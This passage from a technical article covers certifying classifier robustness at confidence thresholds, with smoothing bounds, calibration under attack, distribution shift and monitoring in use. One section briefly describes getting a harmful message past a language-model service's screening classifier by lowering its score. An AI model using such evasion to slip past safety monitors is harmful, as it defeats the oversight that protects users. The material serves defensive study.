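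The column for ordinary training shows that a lenient threshold gives an ordinary network almost no protection against an attacker who aims for a high score. The confidence-calibrated networks do much better against kinds of perturbation they never trained on. But on CIFAR-10 they do slightly worse than adversarial training against the perturbations both trained on. An error of 52% is also far above the 1% targets of the earlier certificates.

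These error rates are also lower bounds, because a stronger attack could find more failures. Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks with 84 restarts in total and counted an image as a failure if any of them succeeded. On SVHN, the best single run against the confidence-calibrated network gave an error of 23.6%, compared with 39.1% for all runs combined. The gap was much smaller for the adversarially trained network, at 52.1% against 56.0%. A defence that flattens the scores makes attacks harder to run, so an operator who uses one attack as the oracle can badly underestimate the failure rate. The later test by Qin and colleagues measured the method's calibration on clean images, so it doesn't show how well the defence resists newer attacks.

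The method suits the symmetric definition, which allows a change of class as long as the score drops. The same network could have a high conditional failure rate under Blohm and colleagues' definition, which counts any change of class as a failure. The training also makes it easier to force rejections, since the network learns to lower its score on perturbed inputs.

### Provable limits on how far a score can move

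Smoothing can limit the change in the score itself. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, average the network's softmax outputs over many noisy copies of the input, where ordinary smoothing only counts which class wins each time. Let e be the average for one class, σ the noise level, and R the Euclidean size of the perturbation. Their first theorem implies that the average after the perturbation lies between

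Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) + R/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table uses σ = 0.5 and R = 0.25.

| Clean score | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.998 |

An operator can use these limits to add a buffer to the threshold. Suppose the system should act only on inputs whose clean score is at least 0.95. If it accepts received inputs only at 0.984 or above, no perturbation of size 0.25 or less can have raised an accepted input from below 0.95. The class is also unchanged, because a class whose average exceeds one half always wins. This covers both ways of pushing a low-scoring input over the threshold, including the one that the asymmetric definition allows. The buffer also rejects clean inputs that score between 0.95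 and 0.984. An input needs a clean score of about 0.996 to guarantee that a perturbation of this size can't cause its rejection.

The same idea works for networks with a known Lipschitz constant L. A perturbation of size ρ changes the logit margin by at most Lρ, so raising the margin threshold by Lρ gives the same protection.

The limits from the first theorem are loose because they use only the average score. An average of 0.55 could come from scores of 1 on 55% of the noisy copies and 0 on the rest, in which case a perturbation of just 0.13σ could bring it below one half. But if every copy scores 0.55, no perturbation can lower the average. The second theorem of Kumar and colleagues therefore uses the share of copies that reach each of several score levels. It applies the first formula to each share and adds the results, weighted by the gaps between the levels. For example, suppose at least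 99% of the copies score 0.6 or more and at least 90% score 0.9 or more. The average is then at least 0.864. With R/σ = 0.5, the first theorem guarantees a score of 0.73 after the perturbation and the second guarantees 0.81.

The shares are estimated from samples, so they need a margin of error. With 100,000 copies and an error probability of 0.001, the margin is about 0.6 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues proved both lower and upper limits but tested only the lower ones. Limiting how far an attacker can raise a score requires the upper ones.

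Emde and colleagues use such limits to bound calibration under attack for predictions whose class is certified and whose confidence score has a proven range. One of their measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence score and 1 for a correct prediction or 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score is largest when every correct prediction has the lowest confidence in its range and every wrong one has the highest, which gives an exact formula for the worst case.

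Suppose 1,000 predictions all score 0.95 and 950 are correct, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated at that score. If an attacker can move each score within the range from 0.874 to 0.984 in the table above, the Brier score can rise from 0.048 to 0.064. The expected calibration error, computed over score groups a tenth wide, can rise much more, from zero to about 17%. This happens if the attacker lowers the scores of all the correct predictions to 0.874 and raises those of all the wrong ones to 0.984, which puts the correct and wrong predictions in separate groups.

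In general, the largest calibration error depends on which group each score falls into, so finding it requires searching over assignments of predictions to groups. Emde and colleagues solve this search only approximately, so their worst-case calibration error is an estimate that may be too low. Their worst-case Brier score, however, is a proven upper bound. Both results apply to a fixed set of predictions and would need a further sampling step to cover future ones.

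### When a low score lets the input through

The harm in each case depends on what the system does with low scores. Some language-model services use a second classifier to screen messages and block those it labels harmful with a high enough score. An attacker can therefore get a harmful message through by lowering its score below the threshold, and all the definitions in the table allow this as long as the class stays the same.

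The required radius is also harder to define for text. Counting changed words is simple, but a paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning. An operator can instead list the kinds of rewording that the classifier should withstand and use an oracle that searches among them, but the bound then covers only those kinds. Even if the classifier is calibrated on ordinary messages, so that predictions scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten, predictions with that score may be right much less often on messages written to mislead it.

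### Shift without an attacker

Inputs can also change because a hospital buys a new scanner or a bank enters a new market. Theorem 4.6 of Blohm and colleagues gives a bound for such cases that depends on Λ, the total variation distance between the old and new data sources. Λ is the largest difference between any event's probability under one source and its probability under the other. If one input in 1,000 is now of a kind that the old source never produced, and the rest are distributed as before, Λ is 0.001.

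A corner of the score–radius plane with a probability of at least ε + Λ in the new source has a probability of at least ε in the old one. An ε-net from the old source therefore contains a point in it. So if the sample has no points in a corner, the corner's probability in the new source is below ε + Λ. The acceptance rate can fall by at most Λ, to p_min − Λ. Dividing the two gives, with statistical confidence 1 − δ,

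Pr( rob(X) < ρ | conf(X) ≥ κ ) < (ε + Λ) / (p_min − Λ),

where X now comes from the new source. The table uses ε = 0.0001, the value from their experiments with attacks.

| Λ | p_min = 1% | p_min = 10% | p_min = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 0.001 | 12% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.005 | No guarantee | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | No guarantee | 11% | 2.1% |

At the 1% acceptance rate that Blohm and colleagues use, a change in one input in 1,000 (Λ = 0.001) raises the limit from 1% to 12%. At Λ = 0.005, the formula gives 102%, which guarantees nothing. A larger sample would not help much, because even with ε close to zero the limit for Λ = 0.001 would be 11%. A lower threshold helps far more, because the shifted inputs then make up a smaller part of the accepted group, so even their complete failure has less effect on the rate.

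The theorem is slightly looser than necessary because it assumes that the share of inputs that are both fragile and accepted rises by Λ while the total share accepted falls by Λ. Both changes can't fully occur together, since the added fragile inputs also count as accepted. In the worst possible shift, accepted fragile inputs replace accepted robust ones and the acceptance rate stays the same. The limit is then (ε + Λ)/p_min, which at an acceptance rate of 1% is 11% for Λ = 0.001 and 51% for Λ = 0.005. By the same reasoning, a bound of r for a threshold fixed in advance becomes r + Λ/p, where p is the acceptance rate. For r = 1%, p = 80% and Λ = 0.005, the new bound is 1.6%.

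Λ is hard to estimate. Blohm and colleagues prove that replacing each input with its score and radius cannot increase the distance between two sources, so it is enough to compare those two numbers. Even so, by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, measuring the acceptance rate during use to within 0.001 at every threshold would take about 2.6 million inputs, and this would not measure the radii. An operator with even a few thousand inputs from the new source would do better to certify on them directly. The theorem is more useful for planning, because it shows how small a shift can undo a certificate at a strict threshold.

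### Certifying on noisy copies

The experiments of Blohm and colleagues raise the same problem. They set aside a fifth of the training images, which is 12,000 for MNIST and 10,000 for CIFAR-10. They then generated 989,534 inputs by repeatedly picking one of these images at random and adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/256 to each pixel. Each original therefore appears about 82 times on average for MNIST and 99 times for CIFAR-10.

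The draws are independent, but their source consists of noisy versions of these particular images. The ε-net theorem gives a valid guarantee for that source. Extending it to new, noise-free images requires Theorem 4.6, and the distance between the two sources may be very large. MNIST digits have a plain black background, so a simple test for grain would separate noisy from clean digits almost every time, which puts Λ close to 1. The distance between the two sources' scores and radii may be much smaller, but Blohm and colleagues do not measure it.

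Adding noise to copies of the original images cannot supply kinds of image that the originals lack, either. If a kind makes up one in 20,000 real inputs, there is about a 61% chance that 10,000 originals include none of it, and making a hundred noisy copies of each original won't add any. If the originals include one such image, about 99 copies of it enter the sample, which is twice its share among real inputs.

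Using each CIFAR-10 original once, without noise, would give 10,000 independent draws. The ε-net formula then supports a joint bound of about 0.7% instead of 0.01%. This would limit the conditional failure rate to 72% at a threshold that accepts 1% of images, and to 1.5% at one that accepts half. Fixing the threshold and radius in advance gives a tighter limit from the same images. If 5,000 are accepted and all are robust, the conditional failure rate is below 0.1% with 99% statistical confidence.

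Blohm and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling only imitates the real data source, but point out that the guarantee held on clean test images in 211 of 230 runs. They trace five of the six violations for the adversarially trained, fully connected MNIST network to a single split of the data, and see a similar pattern for a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training. Without these two experiments, which had 25 runs each, they count 5 violations in 180 runs (2.8%), which they consider close to the permitted 1%.

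The test results suggest that the maps transfer fairly well from noisy to clean images, possibly because noisy copies tend to be more fragile than their originals, which would make the certified radii conservative. But leaving out the runs with the most violations weakens the comparison. If the true rate were 1%, five or more violations in 180 independent runs would occur only about 4% of the time. Unrepresentative originals in one split could also explain a cluster of violations there, and more noisy copies would not correct that.

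### What to monitor in use

The acceptance rate is the easiest thing to monitor, because it requires neither labels nor an oracle. If a system normally accepts 80% of its inputs, the rate over 10,000 inputs has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, so a fall to 78% is very unlikely to be chance. Comparing the full distribution of scores with that of the certification sample can reveal changes that don't affect the acceptance rate. Even the full distribution can miss changes, since an attacker can push some scores up and others down, and a new kind of input can be fragile and still score highly.

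Running the oracle on a random sample of accepted inputs is more informative. As with online certification, if a perturbation smaller than ρ has changed an input's class, the received input must be fragile. A complete verifier would flag every such input, but an attack might fail to find a perturbation that changes the class back. The share of fragile inputs among accepted traffic is therefore an upper bound on the share whose class was changed this way.

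If 459 inputs chosen at random from last week's accepted traffic are all robust, then fewer than 1% of that week's accepted inputs were fragile, with 99% statistical confidence. This check doesn't require the traffic to consist of independent draws, because the operator selects the inputs at random. The result therefore holds even if an attacker sent some of the traffic, but it does not extend to next week.

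For routine monitoring, an alarm that allows a few fragile inputs is more practical. Suppose the usual failure rate is 0.1%, the operator checks 459 accepted inputs a week, and the alarm goes off if four or more are fragile. A false alarm then occurs in about one week in 800. If the failure rate rises to 2%, the alarm has a 98% chance of going off within the first week. If it rises to 1%, the chance is about two thirds.

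When the correct labels arrive later, as they do for loans, the operator can also track accuracy and calibration in each score band. Emde and colleagues warn that attackers can target this monitoring. If abnormal calibration leads the operator to withdraw the classifier, an attacker can shut down the service just by distorting the scores. It is therefore worth planning a milder response in advance, such as sending more inputs to reviewers, and making sure the reviewers have time for them.

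### When to certify again

Any change to the network's weights, including retraining, fine-tuning and compression to lower numerical precision, requires a new certificate because it can move the decision boundaries as well as the scores. A new camera or a different way of resizing images changes how inputs are produced, and can also change what a perturbation of size ρ means in the original image. Lowering the threshold below the certified range admits inputs that the certificate does not cover. Changing the temperature can also do this when there are three or more classes.

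If an attack served as the oracle, a stronger attack is another reason to repeat the certification. The operator can run the new attack on the old certification sample if the source of the inputs has not changed and nobody has used the sample to adjust the classifier or the attack. If the source has changed, the operator needs a sample of inputs collected since the change.

Issuing certificates more often makes it more likely that at least one is false. If each of 52 weekly certificates has a 1% chance of being false, about one will be false every two years on average. For all 52 to hold with 99% statistical confidence, each needs an error probability of about 0.0002. This raises the number of accepted inputs needed each week from 459 to 852, assuming the certificate limits the failure rate to 1% and no failures are observed.
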